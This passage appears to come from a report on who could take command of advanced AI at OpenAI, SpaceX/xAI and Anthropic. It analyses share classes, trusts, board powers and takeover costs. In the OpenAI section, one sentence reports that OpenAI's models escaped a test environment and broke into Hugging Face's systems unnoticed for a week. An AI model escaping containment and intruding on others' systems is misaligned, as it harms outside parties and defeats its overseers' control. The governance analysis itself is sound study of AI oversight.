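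A buyer who got that far could remove three of the nine directors each year, but the Foundation would appoint their replacements. This falls well short of command, though it could make directors more cautious, since those who want to keep their seats have some reason to avoid annoying the shareholders. The campaigners object to the removal power for that reason.

Microsoft's 27% stake would be a large head start in an ordinary takeover, but it therefore helps little in taking control of OpenAI. Its contract with OpenAI may be more valuable. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the October 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any human-level AI (AGI). Earlier terms had excluded AGI. If this access lets Microsoft run its own copy of a superintelligence and decide whose orders that copy follows, then somebody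 who took control of Microsoft would not need OpenAI's board. Whether the access goes that far depends on the detailed terms.

### Whether the Foundation could sell its control

The memorandum does not ban the sale of Class N stock outright, and it leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether to "relinquish" the stock, "if ever". But it gives the Foundation the powers for as long as the Foundation holds the stock, so giving up the stock could end those powers. The wording of the company's charter would determine whether a buyer could exercise them instead.

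Other rules would make a sale difficult. OpenAI (2025) warned investors that any transfer of its equity without the company's written consent would be void. That notice came out three months before the recapitalisation and was aimed at unauthorised dealers, so it may not apply to Class N stock today. The directors' charitable duties matter more. The directors could not lawfully sell control for their own benefit, and they would have to argue that the sale served OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

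The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or to a charter amendment that would end its right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto, but three weeks is long enough to ask a court to intervene.

A patient buyer might therefore try to win over the Foundation's directors rather than buy its stock. There are only eleven directors, and nine also sit on the company's board. The other two serve only the Foundation. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee. The attorneys general had required a second such director, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that seat in September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement.

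The overlap weakens the Foundation as a check on the company, because nine people are supposed to supervise themselves. It weakens the Foundation much less as a takeover defence. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their special powers would mostly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025, a week after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such powers and suggested that it might want them to fend off an unwelcome bidder.

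### What the states required and what the safety committee can stop

OpenAI agreed to these terms because the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the reorganisation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for Delaware's consent. The company must keep the charity's mission. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation is entitled to use OpenAI's research, models and staff. California obtained similar terms, plus regular meetings and a public report on the mission at least once a year.

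The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the directors' papers, but cannot vote.

The committee has used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. It may lack the means to do much more. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff work full-time on the Foundation's oversight of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had taken a week to notice, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier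 warning signs.

The power to stop a release does not give the committee command of the AI. Someone who wanted to use a superintelligence for private ends could give it orders inside the company and might never release it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it might be able to step in, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". A decision about whose orders the AI follows seems like an obvious one to include, and the agreements would be much stronger if they named it.

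### The delayed listing and the argument over disclosure

In May 2026, a month before it filed for a stock market listing, OpenAI defeated Musk's lawsuit to undo its restructuring. A judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

OpenAI is still private. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that he expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), names no source. It describes a private funding round of up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1,250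 billion. Both figures are lower than in September, reportedly because investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected.

A coalition of more than 50 organisations has asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing until the company explains its structure more fully, or to attach conditions to the listing. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that many investors do not realise a charity controls the company. The charity has to put its mission ahead of the share price, and investors could lose money when the two conflict. It could sell its whole 26% stake and still appoint the board. Aguilar and Bracy add that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received a fair price, so a court might later order the company to give the charity more shares.

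Neither OpenAI nor the SEC appears to have replied publicly, but there are partial answers. To list in the United States, OpenAI must publish a prospectus that describes its share classes and main risks, but its prospectus is still confidential. On the price, Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser for its review, and OpenAI says the Foundation's board also had independent advisers. These advisers may have judged the deal fair, but investors cannot check their reasoning unless someone publishes it.

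If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, it would keep control of OpenAI with no claim on the profits. In Grossman and Hart's model, this is the kind of control that a harmful buyer can acquire most cheaply. The danger is smaller if the control is not for sale, and a charity with no shares also has less reason to put profit before safety. But shareholders would have to trust the Foundation's directors almost completely.

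Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive a listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes. The Foundation would have to approve removing those powers. Its directors might agree if new investors insisted, especially since OpenAI has just had to lower its fundraising target.

### How Altman lost his job and got it back

A board with undisputed legal control can still be unable to use it. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the authority to do this and no investor could outvote them, but Altman was chief executive again within five days.

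More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to all of them and helped negotiate Altman's return. Altman had once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff. Most of those who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

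*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the episode to argue that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under pressure from profit-seeking bidders. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders to prevent this. But young companies are short of cash, so they also paid employees and suppliers in equity. This created what the article calls *superstakeholders*, who want profits as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computers.

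Altman's dismissal put at risk a planned sale in which employees could have cashed in some of their equity, and outside investors were considering writing the value of that equity down to zero. When the sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The article offers its account of the motives as speculation. Employees may have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because the directors hardly explained their decision. Money and loyalty both gave employees reason to support him that week, so the events cannot show which mattered more.

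Votes were still necessary for control of OpenAI, though not enough to keep it. The directors' vote removed Altman at once, and he returned only when they agreed to take him back. The employees and Microsoft had no votes on the board, but they won by making the directors' decision too damaging to keep. Altman's supporters also insisted on new directors, which suggests they thought board seats carried power.

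It is less clear that staff would defeat a buyer. In 2023 the board's decision threatened the value of employees' shares. A buyer who paid a 38% premium, as Musk did at Twitter, would make them richer, which could lead them to support a takeover. They would have more reason to resist a buyer who left them holding shares and then neglected the business. The article's proposed remedies, such as paying staff more if the company meets safety goals, might make them more willing to oppose a dangerous buyer as well as a reckless board.

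Staff also have this power only while the company needs them, and it may not need them for long once it has an obedient superintelligence. A supplier of computing power would keep its leverage for longer, because the AI would still need computers to run on. But OpenAI now buys from several suppliers instead of depending on Microsoft alone.

In 2023 Altman's power came from the employees who were willing to follow him out of the company. A chief executive who was also authorised to command an obedient superintelligence would have the AI's help too, and might not need the employees. To dismiss that person, a board would have to change whose orders the AI follows before announcing the vote.

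## SpaceX: a founder's shares with ten votes each

Elon Musk holds most of the shares that choose SpaceX's board, whereas a charity holds the equivalent shares at OpenAI. SpaceX builds rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it sold shares with one vote each to the public, while Musk kept shares with ten votes each. Someone could therefore buy every SpaceX share on the exchange and still be outvoted on who commands a superintelligence built there.

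### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX has three classes of common stock with equal claims on dividends. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten, and Class C shares none. Only Class A trades on the exchange, and no Class C shares were outstanding when SpaceX listed.

SpaceX's first public filing, on 20 May 2026, showed Musk with 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B, as investingLive reported. The amended prospectus of 3 June, *S-1/A#2*, lists the shares behind those percentages as 0.85 billion Class A and 5.57 billion Class B. Together they carried 56.54 billion of the company's 66.46 billion votes, or 85.1%.

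That count includes 350 million shares that Musk had an option to buy but had not bought. It also includes 1.3 billion *restricted shares*, which he can vote now but will own outright only if SpaceX meets certain targets. All of them depend on the company's market value. A billion also require a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, and the rest require huge data centres in space.

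Published figures for Musk's votes differ mainly in which of these shares they count.

| Shares counted besides those Musk owns outright | When | Musk's part of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted shares and options | Before the listing | 85.1% |
| Restricted shares and options | After the listing | 84.4% |
| Restricted shares only | After the listing | 82.4% |
| Neither | Before the listing | About 79% |

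The best figure for the votes Musk could cast after the listing is the prospectus's 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their right to buy extra shares. The Next Web's earlier report, *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), gave him 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Leaving out the restricted shares and the options produces both numbers, as the last row shows.

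The figure today may be slightly different. The charter that SpaceX signed on 15 June authorises 5.325 billion Class B shares, fewer than the 5.696 billion that the prospectus expected to be outstanding. Some holders may have since converted theirs to Class A. Musk has a large majority on either count.

### How he controls the board

Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. That gives them five of the board's eight seats. All the voting shares together elect the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too, so he can fill every seat.

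SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, also names Musk as chairman and chief executive if he is willing to serve. Removing him from either post, or from the board, requires a majority of the Class B votes in addition to any necessary board approval. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters that the provision "is not common", according to *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), a commentary on the filing.

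SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, whereas OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, though they took him back within days. Since SpaceX's board has authority over the company's assets, the directors might try to change whose orders the AI follows while leaving Musk in post. But he can remove the five Class B directors at any time by signing a written consent, without giving a reason or calling a meeting, so they would have to change the AI's settings before he found out.

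Stock exchanges normally require some independence from management, but SpaceX is exempt from much of this as a *controlled company*. Nasdaq uses the term for a company in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need

- a majority of independent directors;
- an independent committee to choose candidates for the board;
- a pay committee made up entirely of independent directors;
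- annual performance evaluations of those committees.

The exemption does not extend to the audit committee, which checks the accounts. SpaceX counted five of its first eight directors as independent, meaning free of compromising ties to the company, so it met the majority standard though it was not required to. It used the exemption for its joint pay and nominations committee. One of that committee's three members is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm's funds hold almost 7% of the Class A shares. An independent director who displeases Musk can still lose the seat.

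Shareholders would also find it hard to restrain Musk in court. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law lets it require anyone suing on its behalf to hold 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Its bylaws rule out class actions and jury trials. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that courts might refuse to enforce some of these limits on lawsuits. Its charter also leaves Musk free to run competing businesses, presumably including another AI developer.

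### Whether the ten votes can be sold, inherited or lost

If Musk sells a Class B share to an outsider, it turns into a Class A share and the buyer gets one vote. The charter applies the same rule to gifts and to binding agreements about how to vote, so an outsider can't buy the votes while Musk keeps the shares. He may pledge the shares as security for a loan, but if the lender seizes them, they become Class A shares.

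However, a Class B share keeps its ten votes if it goes to the holder's spouse, domestic partner, ex-spouse, parent, grandparent, descendant or sibling, or to a sibling's descendant. It also keeps them if it goes to certain trusts or to companies the family wholly owns. Musk's children could therefore inherit the votes, and an ex-wife could receive some of them in a divorce settlement.

Each new holder may then pass the shares to their own family. A son could transfer them to his wife, and she could transfer them to her brother. The charter does not require these transfers to be gifts, so relatives may sell the votes to one another.

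If Musk died, he would probably forfeit the restricted shares, because they depend on his continued employment. His heirs would still have about 89% of the Class B shares and 78% of all the votes if they acted together. He is the trustee of a trust that holds most of the shares he owns outright, and a successor would vote them after his death. The charter allows that successor to be a bank or a professional trustee. Command could therefore pass to someone whom neither the public nor the other shareholders helped choose.

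SpaceX's charter sets no end date for the founder's ten votes per share. Six days before the charter was signed, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, asked the company to convert all its shares to one vote each within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend the ten-vote arrangement.

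Musk could lose control by selling too many shares, but his restricted shares make this unlikely. He has agreed not to sell for 366 days after the prospectus. If he then sold every share he owned outright and the other Class B holders kept theirs, the shares he sold would become Class A. His restricted shares, which he might never earn, would make up about 73% of the remaining Class B, so he would still elect five of the eight directors.

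A buyer's best chance is to get Musk's consent. SpaceX cannot merge with another company unless the Class B holders approve, and in a merger every share must receive the same payment, however many votes it carries, so Musk can't openly charge more for his shares than other holders receive. In the terms of Grossman and Hart's model, a buyer who wants command has to buy all of the profit claims, which were worth about $1.8 trillion at the listing price, instead of the small part attached to the votes.

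The charter leaves some gaps. Payments under a consulting or employment contract do not count towards the equal price, so a buyer could use one to pay Musk extra. With the board's approval, Musk could also let another director vote his Class B shares without converting them. The charter bans payment for voting agreements among Class B holders, but the exception for directors contains no such ban. An outsider might therefore gain command without buying the company if Musk first put them on the board. Shareholders who owned enough shares to sue could challenge such a deal in court.

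### What Musk asked for at Tesla

Tesla, Musk's car company, has one vote per share. In January 2024, when he held about 13% of the stock, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. Without them, he said, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He wanted enough votes to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". He said he would have accepted shares with extra votes, but had been told that Tesla could not create them after going public.

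A shareholder with 25% of the votes is in a strong position. If holders of 60% of the other shares vote in a contested board election, that shareholder needs only about 22% of their votes to win. The other shareholders can still win if nearly all of them vote against that holder. Musk was therefore asking for something close to working control, which shareholders could still take away in an emergency.

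In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award to Musk of up to 12% of the company's stock if he meets a series of targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. Meeting all of them would give him about a quarter of the votes or more. Shortly before the vote, he had told investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" and then be ousted. His existing votes were far too few to force the award through, but he could take his work to another company, and he already had one in xAI. OpenAI's employees had used the same kind of power as a group in 2023.

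Semafor contrasted Musk's complaint about Tesla with the 85% of the votes he was to have at SpaceX. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reported that both boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the companies could agree on an all-share deal by the end of the year. Approval at Tesla would need half of all its shares, as in Twitter's merger, while Musk's Class B votes would decide the matter at SpaceX.

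Merging SpaceX and Tesla could give Musk 56% of the votes in the combined company (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). That is less than he has at SpaceX but more than twice what he asked for at Tesla, and the other shareholders could no longer outvote him. Tesla's shareholders would give up their power to remove him in exchange for shares in the larger company.

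### Evidence on companies with unequal votes

Dual-class listings have become much more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

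Ritter found that since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This does not show that unequal votes improve a company. Founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on extra votes, because investors want the shares anyway. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder loses interest or grows old.

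*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, accepts that a founder's vision may justify extra votes when a company lists, but argues that this advantage tends to fade as markets change and the founder ages. One of its examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties, during a court dispute over his mental capacity.

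Bebchuk and Kastiel also explained why a founder may refuse to give up control that has become harmful. Leaving out the restricted shares, Musk has a claim on about 40% of SpaceX's profits. If his staying in charge reduced the company's value by $100 billion, he would bear $40 billion of the loss, so he would gain by staying if control was worth more than $40 billion to him. If he had sold shares until his claim was 5%, he would bear only $5 billion. A controller who sells shares while keeping the votes therefore has less and less financial reason to step aside. They proposed that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller voted to extend them.

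In *A Private Ordering Defense of a Company's Right to Use Dual Class Share Structures in IPOs* (2018), Bernard Sharfman argues that regulators don't need to restrict founders' choice of share structure, because investors know the terms when a company lists and can pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them. This argument is weaker for index funds, which buy whatever their index contains. It also doesn't cover people outside the company, who may suffer from a bad commander and never had the chance to refuse the shares.

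In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon objected to ending a founder's extra votes on a fixed date. A date chosen at the listing may arrive while the founder is still the best person to run the company, and a controlling shareholder who sees it coming may protect personal interests instead of the company's. They preferred to tie the end of the extra votes to an event, such as the founder's departure.

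There is some evidence that the advantage fades. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. They found that the dual-class companies were valued more highly when they listed but lost this lead over the following years. That fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, though companies that start with unusually high valuations may lose ground for other reasons. Like Ritter's returns, these valuations measure only what shareholders gain.

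### Protection from buyers and protection from Musk

SpaceX's structure addresses the main worry about selling command to the highest bidder. A buyer who valued command at several trillion dollars could outbid every other investor and still not get it, because Musk's shares lose their extra votes if he sells them on the market. Low turnout and proxy contests would not help the buyer either. The public also knows in advance who will be in charge, whereas almost anyone could gain command in an open market.

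But the structure protects Musk just as well if he turns out to be the danger. His judgment could fail, or he could become ill, and no clause in the charter ends his votes if he is incapacitated. The structure also makes him a target for threats and deception, because an outsider who wants command needs only him, instead of having to win over or buy out thousands of scattered shareholders.

The seven-year limit that investors requested would change less than it seems to. If every SpaceX share had one vote, Musk would have about 46% of the votes with his restricted shares and 40% without them. With 60% turnout among the other shareholders, 37.5% is enough to win, so he would probably keep working control. The others could remove him if nearly all of them voted against him, which they cannot do now. But buyers would also know in advance when command could be bought, and they could accumulate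 Class A shares before then. Seven years may also be far too long to wait if the commander of a superintelligence is doing harm.

If Musk's shares stopped carrying ten votes each at his death or incapacity, his family could not inherit those extra votes, and he would not be exposed to a hostile bid in the meantime. His heirs might still have working control because of the size of their holding, but other shareholders could outvote them. SpaceX would have to amend its charter to add this term, which would require Musk's vote.

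## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public shareholders in the minority

At SpaceX one founder can fill every seat on the board. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divided that power between a trust and seven founders when it listed in November 2026, and gave its staff a vote on a few matters. Public shareholders can buy most of the claims on Anthropic's profits, but they cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Anyone who wanted to command a superintelligence built there would need the trust or the founders, whose special shares do not trade on an exchange.

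### The five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, calls the arrangement "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | If the holder sells or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One each, but 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Full | The buyer gets the vote |
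| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Full | Generally becomes Class A if the buyer is unaffiliated |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in that company |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | Has no expiry date |
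| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | The employee loses it on joining a competitor |

The *general vote* covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F shares always carry 50.1% of this vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

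The Anthropic founders' votes hardly depend on how many shares they keep, unlike Musk's at SpaceX. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic set up to give money away, holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders own about a tenth of the company now. After their gifts they would own about 2% and would keep their 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away as much as 98% of their shares and still have a say in Class F.

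Management may also keep control of the votes on some donated shares. Two irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These votes make little difference while the founders have a majority, but they would matter if Class F lapsed.

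### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023 and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust is a mission guardian. Since February 2026 it has been entitled to elect four of the seven directors, although filling one of those four seats requires additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

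The trust currently has four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

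The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must give advance notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. With four trustees in office, three can decide who joins. A buyer who won over those three could therefore gain a majority of the board without owning a share. Bribing them would be illegal, but a buyer might persuade them honestly or deceive them.

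*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be correct if the trust acts through its directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to anyone, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The trust could then replace directors who were about to approve something it opposed.

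Four directors are a majority, so they could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and change whose orders the AI follows. In early October, however, the trust had only three directors in place. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's appointees had resigned in May and that the trust had not filled the seat. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. Dario Amodei had the casting vote if the board split three to three, so the trust's directors could not outvote him on most matters. The casting vote did not apply where he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would over his own dismissal.

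Class F belongs to a company whose members are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic still considers an eighth person, Ben Mann, a co-founder, but he is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If a majority of the members cannot agree on how to vote, Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as Class A votes.

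That rule can occasionally let ordinary shareholders decide an election. Seven founders voting on two slates of candidates cannot tie, but six can split three to three, and the slate that most Class A votes favour would then win. A buyer with most of the Class A shares would therefore need the support of only three founders out of six, compared with four out of seven.

### What every Class A share would buy

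Buying every Class A share, apart from any that the founders have to keep to stay in their company, would cost almost $1 trillion before any premium. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, and Class A is at most about 66% of the company. Amazon has 14.6% of the stock, Google 13.4% and the Public Benefit Fund about 5%, all in Class N. The other suppliers that bought shares alongside the listing added about 1% more.

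For that money the buyer would receive two thirds of the profits and 49.9% of the general vote. As long as the founders agreed among themselves, the buyer would not choose any directors, because Class F would elect three and the trust the other four. The buyer could not force a merger either, because a merger needs the board's approval first.

A buyer of Class A shares would be in a far worse position than a Twitter shareholder who bought half the stock. The buyer would spend a trillion dollars and still not be in command, so the danger in buying Class A is mostly to the buyer. Class F and Class T carry decisive votes but no profits, so in Grossman and Hart's model they would be the cheapest targets for a harmful buyer if their holders could sell them freely.

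Class F lapses 90 days after five of the seven founders have left Anthropic, and Class A then carries the whole general vote. Someone who owned all the Class A shares would elect three directors and could veto a merger or a charter amendment, but the trust would still elect four directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

Those three seats would also become much cheaper, because the buyer would no longer need every share. At 60% turnout among the other Class A holders, the buyer could win them with 37.5% of the class, which is about 25% of the company, or $370 billion at the November price. Three directors could read the board's papers and argue for a change in command, but they would need a fourth vote to make it.

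Nobody can say when this will happen. The founders might stay for decades, or several might die or leave within a short time. An AI company's most important years could come before or after this happens.

### Non-voting shares that gain votes when sold

Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares in Anthropic, but if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each. Musk's Class B shares, by contrast, lose nine of their ten votes when he sells them to an outsider.

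Assume that Class A is 66% of the company before any sale. The new votes would then be divided as follows.

| Seller of its whole stake | New holders' part of Class A | Part of the general vote while Class F exists | Part after Class F lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (14.6% of the company) | 18.1% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| Google (13.4%) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Both (28.0%) | 29.8% | 14.9% | 29.8% |

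While Class F exists, these sales would not reduce the founders' voting power, but they would dilute the votes of the other Class A holders. After Class F lapsed, a single buyer of both stakes would nearly have working control of the three general seats. At 60% turnout among the other holders, that buyer would need about 15% of their votes to win.

An investor could get almost 30% of the votes through private deals with two sellers, Amazon and Google, instead of buying slowly on the exchange. Neither company can vote its own shares, but they can have a great deal of influence over who does. The word "unaffiliated" should stop either company from gaining votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, though it might be harder to prevent a sale to a friendly outsider. The Public Benefit Fund's shares are also Class N, so selling them to pay for its gifts may create new votes too.

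Both companies have other kinds of influence. Seven suppliers and chipmakers, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Google still offers Anthropic another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The leverage these contracts provide resembles Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI in 2023. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

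The listing has probably weakened this leverage for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, so it could pay that year's commitments even if its suppliers stopped lending. But the money would not replace chips that a supplier refused to deliver, and the commitments after that year total hundreds of billions of dollars.

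### How shareholders or staff could remove the trust

A buyer who cannot outvote the trust might try to abolish it, and its designers left a way to do this. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees and shareholders could agree to amend the arrangement, as could the trustees and directors for an initial period. A supermajority of shareholders, meaning some fraction well above half, could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The designers called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

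The required supermajority would grow with experience and as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. This makes sense as a defence against buyers, because command of a stronger AI is worth more. But the defence is limited, because the threshold can rise only from two thirds to 100%, while the value of command could grow a hundredfold.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, took a much less favourable view in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, that the public could not see the details, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

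When loops read the charter in October 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust also seemed to be a party to a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

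Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus nineteen days later. Rijo's list of the filed documents also includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a Voting Agreement. Private companies often end voting agreements when they go public, so this one may no longer exist. Anthropic has blacked out parts of its contracts with suppliers, including the revenue targets attached to Google's financing and several prices at which debt converts into shares. A buyer would need those figures to estimate the suppliers' leverage or future stakes.

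The prospectus also gave employees a say, through Class E stock. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees would get special stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can instead use their Class E votes, which they lose if they join a competitor. A buyer cannot buy these votes on the exchange, so they are a better safeguard than votes attached to ordinary shares. But many employees may also own shares, so a high enough offer might win their support.

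### What a shareholder supermajority would mean now

Class F changes what a shareholder failsafe does. The founders would start with more than half of the general vote, and outside investors, who have at most 49.9%, could never reach a supermajority without them.

If the threshold is a fraction *q* of the general vote, the founders need the support of a fraction *x* of Class A, where

0.501 + 0.499*x* = *q*.

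The table shows this for three possible thresholds. It also shows the stake a buyer would need if the same threshold applied to Class A after Class F lapsed, again assuming Class A is 66% of a $1.5 trillion company.

| Threshold | Class A support the founders need now | Part of the company a buyer needs after Class F lapses | Cost before any premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33% | 44% | $660bn |
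| 75% | 50% | 50% | $740bn |
| 85% | 70% | 56% | $840bn |

The founders own about 15% of Class A shares, so at a two-thirds threshold they would need only another 18%. If the trust's four seats then went to the general vote, Class F would elect the whole board. Removing the trust today would therefore put the founders in command, even if an outside investor had paid for the campaign.

If the rule counted every share with a claim on profits, Amazon and Google could vote their 28% on the trust's future, although they cannot vote for directors. Together they could block any removal that needed more than 72% of the vote. If the rule also required separate consent from the employees, no number of purchased shares would be enough.

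The procedure for using a shareholder failsafe can matter as much as the percentage of votes it requires. Charter amendments start with the board, and the trust chooses most of the board, so a useful failsafe has to let shareholders start the process themselves, by calling a meeting or collecting written consents. It also has to work before the trustees can block it. If their directors could issue new voting shares to a friendly holder during the campaign, shareholders with a bare supermajority might lose it before the votes were counted.

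### Buying to the threshold, raising profits and selling

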